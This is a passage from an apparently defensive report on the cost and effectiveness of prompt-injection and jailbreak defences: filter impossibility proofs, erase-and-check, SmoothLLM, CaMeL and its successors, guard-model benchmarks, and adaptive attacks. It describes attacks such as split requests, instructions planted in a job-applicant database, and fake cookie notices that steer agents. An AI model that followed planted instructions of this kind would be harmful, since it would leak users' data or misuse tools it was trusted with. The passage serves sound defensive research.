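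An attacker who gets harmful text from a model in harmless parts has to know how to put them together. Any model will supply the letters of the alphabet, for example, but they are useless to someone who doesn't already know the text. When the parts are actions, combining them may take no skill. Ten $80 refunds each pass a $500 cap on single refunds but together cost the shop $800. A filter that checks one message at a time would miss this, but code that keeps a running total for each customer would stop it.

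### Filters with less computing power than the model

Most guard models are smaller and faster than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on such filters. For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there is a source of adversarial prompts that runs about as fast, and a language model that responds to them with harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than this model can tell the two sources apart.

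The theorem holds if time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that take a set, much longer time to solve, however many computers work on them in parallel. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large secret primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Cryptographers believe that a solver who doesn't know the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on, t times in a row. The puzzle's maker can use the primes to shrink the exponent first. If n has 2,048 bits, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications, even when t is a billion. The proof hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle, which the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

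The theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That warning is fair, but it gives a retailer little reason to think that its rented assistant solves puzzles hidden in refund requests.

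The theorem doesn't cover a filter that is as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues consider such a filter pointless, because the operator could use it instead of the model and would still have to ask whether the filter itself is safe. This objection is weaker for a shop than for an AI developer, because a shop can run the same rented model a second time, without tools, to check a proposed refund. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internals, as Anthropic's probe does.

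The paper also proves a stronger version of this result, in which the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In that case, even a filter slower than the model fails (formally, any polynomial-time filter), and the proof needs a weaker cryptographic assumption. This version matters mainly to someone who doesn't trust the model's supplier.

For filters on the output, Ball and colleagues prove that no efficient filter can tell some harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs longer than the model. This proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. It does not apply to an $800 refund on an $80 lamp, which is easy to recognise as harmful.

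### What the theorems leave open

These results rule out a filter that is always right, but they don't determine how often a real filter will be wrong. Virus scanners are useful even though Rice's theorem also applies to them. A customer who lies about a manager's approval is not using ciphers or time-lock puzzles. A filter could miss 2 per cent of such lies or 60 per cent without contradicting any theorem, so the rate has to be measured.

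The results affect what a buyer should pay for a filter. A vendor can't justify a higher price by promising to catch everything, because the arguments of Glukhov and colleagues apply to both a $150-a-month filter and a custom-trained one. The theorem about faster filters gives some reason to prefer a larger filter, but only against a model built for the proof.

### The confused deputy

The way language models work is another reason to doubt that filters can be enough. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which fixed SQL injection. In such a query, the programmer gives the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out what the command does before it fills in the customer's entry. SQL injection has been around for almost 30 years, and attacks peaked around 2010. Even with a complete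 fix available, it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attacks rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from language models, for which there may never be a complete fix.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. A refund assistant fits this description because the shop lets it issue refunds and the customer can't issue them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check the authority of whoever is asking. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it can't do this reliably, since the request and the supposed proof of authority reach it as the same kind of text.

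An operator who accepts this argument should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and ask what the worst result would be. Ordinary code then has to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the job may not suit a language model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures can reveal it.

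This argument is about current models and is not a proof, so a future design might keep instructions and data apart. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models.

### Two early certificates

In 2023, much jailbreak research studied machine-optimised strings added to harmful requests. Two defences from that year came with mathematical guarantees against such strings.

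*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to a maximum of d tokens removed. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter would flag on its own. One of the versions checked is then exactly the original request, so the system must block the prompt.

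The guarantee holds for every possible ending of that length, including ones nobody has invented yet. The filter's guaranteed accuracy on harmful requests with such endings equals its accuracy on plain harmful requests, which was 92 per cent for a filter based on the language model Llama 2 and 100 per cent for one based on DistilBERT, a small trained classifier. Without the erasing step, 12 optimised tokens made the DistilBERT filter miss every attack.

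The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These figures are for a prompt of 100 tokens, including the added ones.

| Added tokens | Filter checks per prompt |
|---|---|
| Up to 20, at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20, in one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |

These calls go to the filter, which can need much less computing than the main model. Using DistilBERT on one data-centre graphics processor, Kumar and colleagues took 0.3 seconds to check a prompt for a single block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds for six scattered tokens. Each extra check also raises the chance of flagging an honest customer. In the version that erases only from the end, the two filters wrongly flagged about 2 to 3 per cent of harmless prompts.

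The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests, because erasing parts of the new wording can't recover the original. It is also useless if the filter can't recognise the original request as harmful, for example when someone politely lies about a broken lamp.

SmoothLLM, the method that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, has a more conditional guarantee. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, use N copies with q per cent of the characters changed in each. A separate judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns one of the answers on the winning side. The guarantee assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the string, the authors calculate α, the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack. The chance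 that the whole system defeats it is then

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the system stops the attack 99.4 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2, it does so only 3 per cent of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. The attacker chooses the string, and nothing forces the attacker to choose a fragile one.

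Robey and colleagues typically use up to 20 altered copies of a prompt, each with its own model call. The alterations also make the model's answers worse. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. A variant that answers the unaltered prompt when the vote indicates no jailbreak avoided this kind of loss on a test of instruction-following, but it still needs all the extra calls.

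### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a defence that doesn't try to recognise attacks. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

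1. A planning model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To get the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model must return a value of a fixed type, in this case an email address.
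4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to the value. They record where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from an untrusted value is also untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their tags. The policy might allow emails to known addresses and ask the user about any others.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the planning model never receives that instruction, so the program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model has no tool for forwarding anything. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds however the attacker words the instruction.

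The hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design, which used two models but no tags, had this gap, and CaMeL adds tags and policies to close it. The plan works much like a parameterised query, fixing the command before the values are filled in. In both cases, a bad value, such as another customer's order number, can still do harm.

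### Attacks that CaMeL does not stop

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's threat model, which treats the user's prompt, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted. If a customer lies to the refund assistant, the lie is part of the trusted user prompt and goes straight to the planning model. CaMeL therefore suits an email assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it, much better than a public refund desk.

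The quarantined model still reads hostile text, so if the plan contains a choice, an attacker may be able to influence which branch the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and showed that when the plan included a step for closing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement could make the agent click through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help here because a click, unlike a refund call, has no fixed meaning that a policy can check.

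Tracking the tags correctly is also difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that reveals something about a secret bank balance by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL tags a variable as secret only when the line that changes it runs, so if the program skips that line, the variable still reveals something about the balance but carries no tag. CaMeL had no formal proof that would have exposed such gaps.

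Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk of tiring users with approval requests in a passage Willison quotes.

### How many tasks CaMeL loses

The loss varies widely with the test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, a set of assistant tasks with planted injections. The paper reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The rival system, which lets the model read each result before choosing the next step, completed 59.

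*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, however, and Garby and colleagues report that turning the policies on halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking section. The full system may therefore lose considerably more than 13 points.

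Much of the difficulty arises because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Some requests, such as asking the assistant to do whatever Anna's email says, don't fit the design at all because the steps are in the untrusted text.

A loss of 13.4 points means 134 more requests in 1,000 fail, far more than most filters block. The loss would probably be smaller for a shop assistant with three tools and predictable outputs, since the benchmark tasks are long and varied.

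CaMeL's benefit can also be hard to see in a test. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They warn against reading this as immunity, because attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model in large trials. An operator who adopts CaMeL mostly gains protection against attacks that are not yet known.

### Successors in 2026

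CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several agents work together. Their test used three agents, all running CaMeL. Someone had planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent and told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The summary included the planted instruction, and the coordinator pasted it all into its message. The third agent treated that message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

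The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of injected tasks without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Switching to multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

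*CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a shop could require every plan to confirm who owns an order before issuing a refund. CaMeL would detect a missing check only when it reached the refund, after running the earlier steps. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and gives the planning model the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, so that the model can write a better plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects safe plans.

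Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved, with the proof checker Lean, that its tracking of secret and untrusted data is sound. A program can still declare an untrusted value trusted, but only in an explicit step that a reviewer can find. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

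In work by Foerster and colleagues, agents that operate a computer retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, because the planning model had to prepare for whatever might be on the screen.

Using only one part of CaMeL may provide no protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a reduced version that only checks an agent's shell commands (text commands to the operating system) against a policy derived from the user's request. This version did not measurably reduce successful attacks, though the paper limits this finding to its own adaptation.

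## Tests on fixed attack sets: accuracy, delay and blocked customers

Many researchers measure a filter's miss rate on a fixed attack set, a list of known attacks that they collect before the test and do not change in response to the filter. They run the filter on these attacks to get its detection rate (100 per cent minus the miss rate), and on a set of harmless requests to get its false positive rate. Both rates depend heavily on which attacks and harmless requests the researchers include.

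### The perplexity filter

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple filter against machine-optimised strings, which usually look like gibberish. A language model reads the prompt and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt X with |X| tokens, the filter calculates

log(perplexity) = −(1/|X|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

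and blocks the prompt if the result reaches a threshold T. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as unsure about each token as if it had to pick from 40 equally likely ones.

Suppose a customer's message has 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10, and an attacker adds 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The message's perplexity rises from 10 to about 40. The same string would raise it less in a longer message, so Jain and colleagues also tested a version that scores the text in chunks of ten tokens and blocks the prompt if any chunk's perplexity is too high. In this example, a chunk of pure gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000.

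The attack strings were 20 tokens long. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a public list of plainly worded harmful requests. On five open models, the basic filter let through at most 1 per cent of the attack prompts, and the version with chunks let through none.

Every plain request in AdvBench also passes the filter at that threshold. Fluent text has low perplexity whatever it asks for, so the filter does not stop a well-written but false refund claim.

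It also blocks many honest users. On ordinary instructions from a public test set, the basic filter flagged 6.3 per cent on average and the version with chunks 8.9 per cent, with rates ranging from 2.5 to 16 per cent depending on the model. At a million requests a month, a rate of 6.3 per cent would block 63,000 requests and cost the furniture retailer about $315,000 at $5 each. The retailer's own rate might be higher, because customers paste in order numbers and part codes that a language model can't predict. Jain and colleagues call it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten, and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

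### A small classifier and a decoding rule

To catch fluent attacks, a filter has to respond to what the text means. One way that takes little compute is to use an embedding, a list of numbers that a small model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into 384 numbers and trains standard classifiers to use them to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter blocks a prompt if this probability is 0.25 or above. It belongs at level three because it needs training, but its embedding model has only 33 million parameters, while many guard models have 8 billion or more.

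The training data contained 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. The test used 2,568 harmful prompts from other sources and 2,000 harmless ones. The best classifier caught 95.9 per cent of the harmful prompts. The harmful test prompts are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers reworded prompts from two of the three sources to expand them from 100 and 315 prompts to 800 each.

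The false positive rate is unclear. The paper reports that 95.2 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies that the classifier blocked roughly 5 or 6 per cent of the harmless prompts. But the paper also reports that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, in which case the classifier would have blocked none of them.

The classifier that caught 95.9 per cent of attacks took 70 ms on average, and its slowest 1 per cent of requests took more than 460 ms. Ahmed and colleagues timed only 100 requests, so the 460 ms figure is based on one or two of them. The 37.6 ms delay given in the paper's summary is for a slightly less accurate classifier and leaves out some overheads.

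In tests of three specific kinds of attack, the filter caught all 60 prompts with gibberish endings. It also caught all 100 prompts written in Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits, after a fixed rule decoded them. Decoding takes less than 0.1 ms, and without the rule the filter caught only 7 per cent of these prompts. It caught none of the 60 prompts that put a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template, such as a research scenario.

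With the threshold lowered to 0.03, the filter caught all 60 of these, but Ahmed and colleagues chose that value after seeing how the attacks scored. At 0.07 the filter again caught none. An operator facing a new template would not know which threshold to choose.

### Do larger guard models catch more?

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten filters on 210 jailbreaks spread over several turns and 800 harmless conversations. One of the ten is the paper's own filter, also called DeepContext, which keeps a summary of the conversation and updates it after each message. The third column below is calculated from the published detection rates and shares of flags that were correct.

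| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Delay per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 19 ms |
| DeBERTa injection detector | 61% | 9.8% | 4 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 60% | 5.0% | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 57% | 3.1% | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano, prompted as a judge | 55% | 3.4% | 317 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 8.3% | 81 ms |
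| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 42% | 5.9% | 43 ms |
| AWS prompt attack filter | 40% | 19% | 235 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 36% | 1.8% | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 1.8% | 77 ms |

In one test, Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, caught more attacks than Llama Guard 4, a guard model about 140 times its size, and took a tenth of the time. On a set of single-message jailbreaks, Llama Guard 4 caught 86 per cent of the attacks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 50 per cent. Prompt Guard 2 did worse there because the harmless prompts cover similar topics to the harmful ones, and telling them apart requires understanding the request. Granite Guardian caught every attack in that set, but about a third of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

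The larger guards seem to perform worse on long conversations. Llama Guard 4's F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 when it was given only the last five turns instead of the whole conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that the harmless opening of a conversation dilutes the signs of an attack. However, an attacker who knows how many turns the guard sees can spread the attack over more turns than that.

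DeepContext's lead calls for some caution because its developers built the test. Three of the collections they drew on also supplied training data, although they kept the individual samples separate. Even the filters that flagged least would block about 18,000 of every million honest conversations.

Rankings also change with the subject. *GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models and found that many did much better on some kinds of risk than on others. Newer models covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on the common ones. The retailer would therefore learn more from a few hundred of its own refund conversations than from any published average.

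### Using a large model to check every message

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether each message is an attack. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, using NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks around a model. Their assistant reads computer logs for a company's security staff and recommends responses, such as blocking an internet address. Outsiders can get text into those logs, for example by sending it in a web request.

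The test had 200 hostile records and 1,000 harmless log lines. The researchers took 150 harmful prompts from three public lists and placed them inside realistic log entries. They made the other 50 by disguising such prompts with look-alike letters, Base64, invisible characters or a fake system label.

An open model with 14 billion parameters, asked to classify each record, caught 25 per cent of the attacks and flagged no harmless lines. With NeMo Guardrails added, the same model caught 94.5 per cent and flagged one harmless line. The input check, a single call to the model, made all of those catches, so the improvement probably comes from the check's wording, which explains the difference between a log that describes an attack and a log that contains orders to the model.

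The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single Apple computer, and one request in twenty took more than 27 seconds. A request that passes needs three model calls in a row: to check the input, write the answer and check the answer. A blocked request needs only the first call and took about half a second. Most of the 14 seconds must therefore go on writing and checking the answer. The 0.31-second baseline spent little time on either.

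Koutidis and colleagues then put two cheaper checks in front.

| Set-up | Attacks caught | Harmless lines flagged | Model calls per request | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Fixed rules, then full system | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model, then full system only for suspects | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

The rules caught all 50 disguised attacks without a model call or a false alarm, but the researchers had written them to undo exactly the four disguises in the test. They caught only one attack that the full system missed. The rules slightly reduced the number of model calls because 50 of the 1,200 records carried a disguise. If one request in 1,000 were hostile, they would save almost no calls, though they would also add almost no overhead.

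The small model, with 3 billion parameters, made the system much faster by letting most requests skip the full check, but it also let through many attacks in well-formed text. When the researchers sent everything it classified as harmless to the full system, detection returned to 95 per cent, but the average number of calls rose to 3.64, more than with no small model. A two-stage design needs a first stage that rarely misses attacks. Anthropic tried to achieve this by reading the protected model's internal activity.

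One false alarm in 1,000 is also weak evidence of how often customers would be blocked. The true rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and log lines written by machines look much less like attacks than an angry complaint does. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable where a person approves each action anyway, but not for something like a login. Similarly, a shop could tolerate 14 seconds before a refund, but not before every chat reply.

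### Harmless text with suspicious words

A filter that has learned to react to phrases common in attacks may block a customer who writes, "Please ignore my previous message, I gave the wrong order number." *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for this problem. To build it, *InjecGuard* selected words that are much more common in prompt injections than in ordinary requests, removed unsuitable ones, and had language models write harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words. Because all the sentences are harmless, any that a filter flags is a false positive. The test has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

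*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on these sentences. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8 per cent with one trigger word to 10.6 per cent with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5 per cent, and WildGuard's from 0.9 to 2.7 per cent. The counts are small (3.5 per cent is four out of 113 sentences), but all three guards did worst on the sentences with the most trigger words.

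ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing. A filter that never flags anything would get the same perfect score, so a buyer should consider this result only alongside a detection rate for the same kind of attack.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the commercial filters of several model platforms and found similar problems. The filters often blocked harmless requests to review computer code, and they missed some role-play attacks. The checks on outputs rarely blocked anything harmless, but they also failed to stop some of the harmful replies that followed a missed attack.

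Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses three sets of test prompts: 1,699 that are partly synthetic, 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot (about 7 per cent of them toxic), and 450 handwritten prompts, 250 of which are safe but contain alarming words. The headline score gives each set equal weight, so one handwritten prompt counts about eleven times as much as one real message. The results on real messages are the better starting point for an operator who wants to know how many customers a filter will block. Artificial Analysis produced the benchmark in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose own guard models are among those compared, but states that it did the analysis independently.

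### How much delay a filter adds

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, give a formula for a service with separate guards on the input and the output:

total delay = T(input guard) + T(model) + T(output guard) + 2T(network)

They also cite Albrethsen and colleagues' range of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn for guard models. The upper figure is doubtful. Albrethsen and colleagues give it for Granite Guardian in their discussion, but their table of measurements lists the same model at 125 ms and shows no time above 317 ms.

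For a chat service, the total delay matters less than how soon the customer sees the first words. Most assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, but Artificial Analysis points out that a check on the output may force the service to hold the text back. The table below uses invented but plausible times. The model shows its first words after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 3 seconds, and each guard takes 0.1 seconds plus 0.05 seconds for the network.

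| Defence | Model calls | First words appear | Reply complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 s | 3.00 s |
| Fixed rules on the input | 1 | 0.50 s | 3.00 s |
| Guard on the input, before the model starts | 2 | 0.65 s | 3.15 s |
| Guard on the input, alongside the model | 2 | 0.50 s | 3.00 s |
| Guard on the complete output | 2 | 3.15 s | 3.15 s |
| Guards on input and output, in sequence | 3 | 3.30 s | 3.30 s |

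Guards on both the question and the reply lengthen the whole exchange by only 10 per cent, but the customer waits more than six times as long for any text to appear. An operator can save a call by using one guard to check the question and reply together, but the main model then has to process every hostile question first.

Published figures can also understate the delay in a busy service. Artificial Analysis sent the guards one request at a time, mostly on powerful data-centre processors, whereas real requests arrive together and may have to queue. Agents add further delay because their tool results also need screening. Checking ten results one after another, at 0.15 seconds each, adds 1.5 seconds.

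Khatri and colleagues avoid most of the delay with a probe inside the main model, as Anthropic does. The probe ran alongside the model's own work and took under 1 ms. Its F1 score was 99 per cent on one set of prompts, but the researchers tested only that set's plainly worded requests, not its jailbreaks. On two other sets, it scored 83 and 84 per cent.

Defences with several stages add far more delay. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) tested one that checks an assistant at several points as it retrieves and uses documents. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 56.7 per cent when each check started afresh to 30.3 per cent when the checks shared a running estimate of the user's intent. On 100 ordinary questions, the defence raised the average response time from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds.

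It also used an estimated 3,500 to 5,000 extra input tokens and 800 to 1,200 extra output tokens per question. At invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, this would add $7,500 to $11,000 a month for a service handling a million requests. Computation is therefore a small part of the bill only for simple designs, such as AWS's hosted filter.

### Tuning a filter on 50 prompts

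An operator who can't change the model can still adjust its instructions and the filter's threshold. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tried all 48 combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter settings on a small open model. The tests used 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. The filter, an off-the-shelf classifier, added about 0.1 seconds to replies that took seven to nine seconds.

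| Filter setting, with no extra instructions | Malware requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts with a reply rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| "Mild": blocks scores of 0.5 or more | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| "Strict": blocks scores of 0.8 or more | 38% | 90% | 32% |

Despite its name, the strict setting has a higher threshold than the mild one, so it should block less. It did better on malware requests by three prompts out of 50, which is probably chance. The true rate behind the 48 per cent in the first row could be anywhere from about 34 to 62 per cent.

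The same classifier also decided which attacks had succeeded, so the filter and the judge would miss the same harmful replies, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. The jailbreak results are also odd, because the mild filter replaces every reply that the classifier scores at 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet the classifier still counted 90 per cent of jailbreaks as successful. The classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, so it may have rated some refusals as harmful because of the prompts they answered.

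Abdulkadir also used a standard optimisation program to search for good settings. The program tried 24 combinations on ten prompts from each set and took about an eighth as long as the full search. The settings it found did about as well as those from the full search when Abdulkadir tested them on all 50 prompts. An operator could use the same method to save time, but would need more prompts, a separate judge and a final test on prompts not used in the search.

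Testing a filter on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of its miss rate for attacks of the same kind. If a filter catches all 60 attacks in a test, its miss rate for other attacks from the same source is probably below 5 per cent. If it caught all 6,000 in a larger test, that limit would fall to 0.05 per cent. Neither limit applies if an attacker uses a different kind of attack.

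## Tests against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the defence until it works. Two groups of tests with adaptive attackers produced results that look contradictory. In one, the attackers broke all 12 defences they tried. In the other, Anthropic's paid testers found one serious weakness in more than 1,700 hours.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

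Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Three add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised safety instruction. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the main model on known attacks. Four are detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor). The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a test that is meant to be hidden from the attacker.

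The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs, whose fixed plans would have defeated the attack in most of the chosen scenarios.

All four kinds of attacker work in a loop, in which they propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. The first kind uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. The second is a language model trained to write attacks by reinforcement learning, which means training on a score. The third is a search program in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts from a pool. The fourth is people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

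Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences by running the search program on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of assistant tasks with planted injections. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, and the last column gives the results when they repeated the search with GPT-5 Mini. A search counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

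| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median attempts to first success | Search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
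| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

Attack success against the paper's two prompting defences rose from as low as 1 per cent on fixed attacks to above 95 per cent under search. The 1 per cent figure is for Spotlighting on a MetaSecAlign model, which had already been trained to resist injections and let through only 5 per cent without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly lowered the success rate of even the fixed attack. The two rates also measure different things, because the fixed attack is one template and the search gets up to 800 tries. That difference explains only part of the rise, since the typical successful search on Gemini needed just 14 tries.

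Trained models did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with search. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98 per cent of the time against RPO.

Keeping the defence secret didn't help much either. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON treats the call as coming from planted text. On the open model Llama 3.3, the search program got past this check in 76 per cent of scenarios when it wasn't told about the check, and in 95 per cent when it was given a description of it.

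GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with or without a defence. Spotlighting seems to have helped it, cutting the share of searches that succeeded from 75 to 47 per cent, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defences add no robustness. The choice of 80 scenarios alone can't explain so large a gap. However, Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and found that results varied a lot between runs. They expect a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

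### What detectors are still good for

PIGuard held up best of the detectors, but with it in place Gemini completed 39 per cent of harmless tasks instead of 74, a bigger loss than CaMeL caused on AssetOpsBench. PromptGuard caused almost no loss of harmless tasks, but it also stopped almost no attacks.

The detectors failed largely because many successful injections read like routine company policy, with no obvious attack in them. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag real policies. Nasr and colleagues add that combining several detectors doesn't solve the problem, since their attacks got past those too.

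They do concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them useful as one part of a larger defence. Their figures support this more for some detectors than for others. On Gemini, PIGuard cut the success of the fixed attack from 30 per cent to zero and Protect AI halved it, but PromptGuard and Model Armor only reduced it to 26 and 28 per cent. An operator who wants a simple filter against copied attacks should therefore test it on such attacks first, because some filters stop few of them.

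### What the attackers knew and spent

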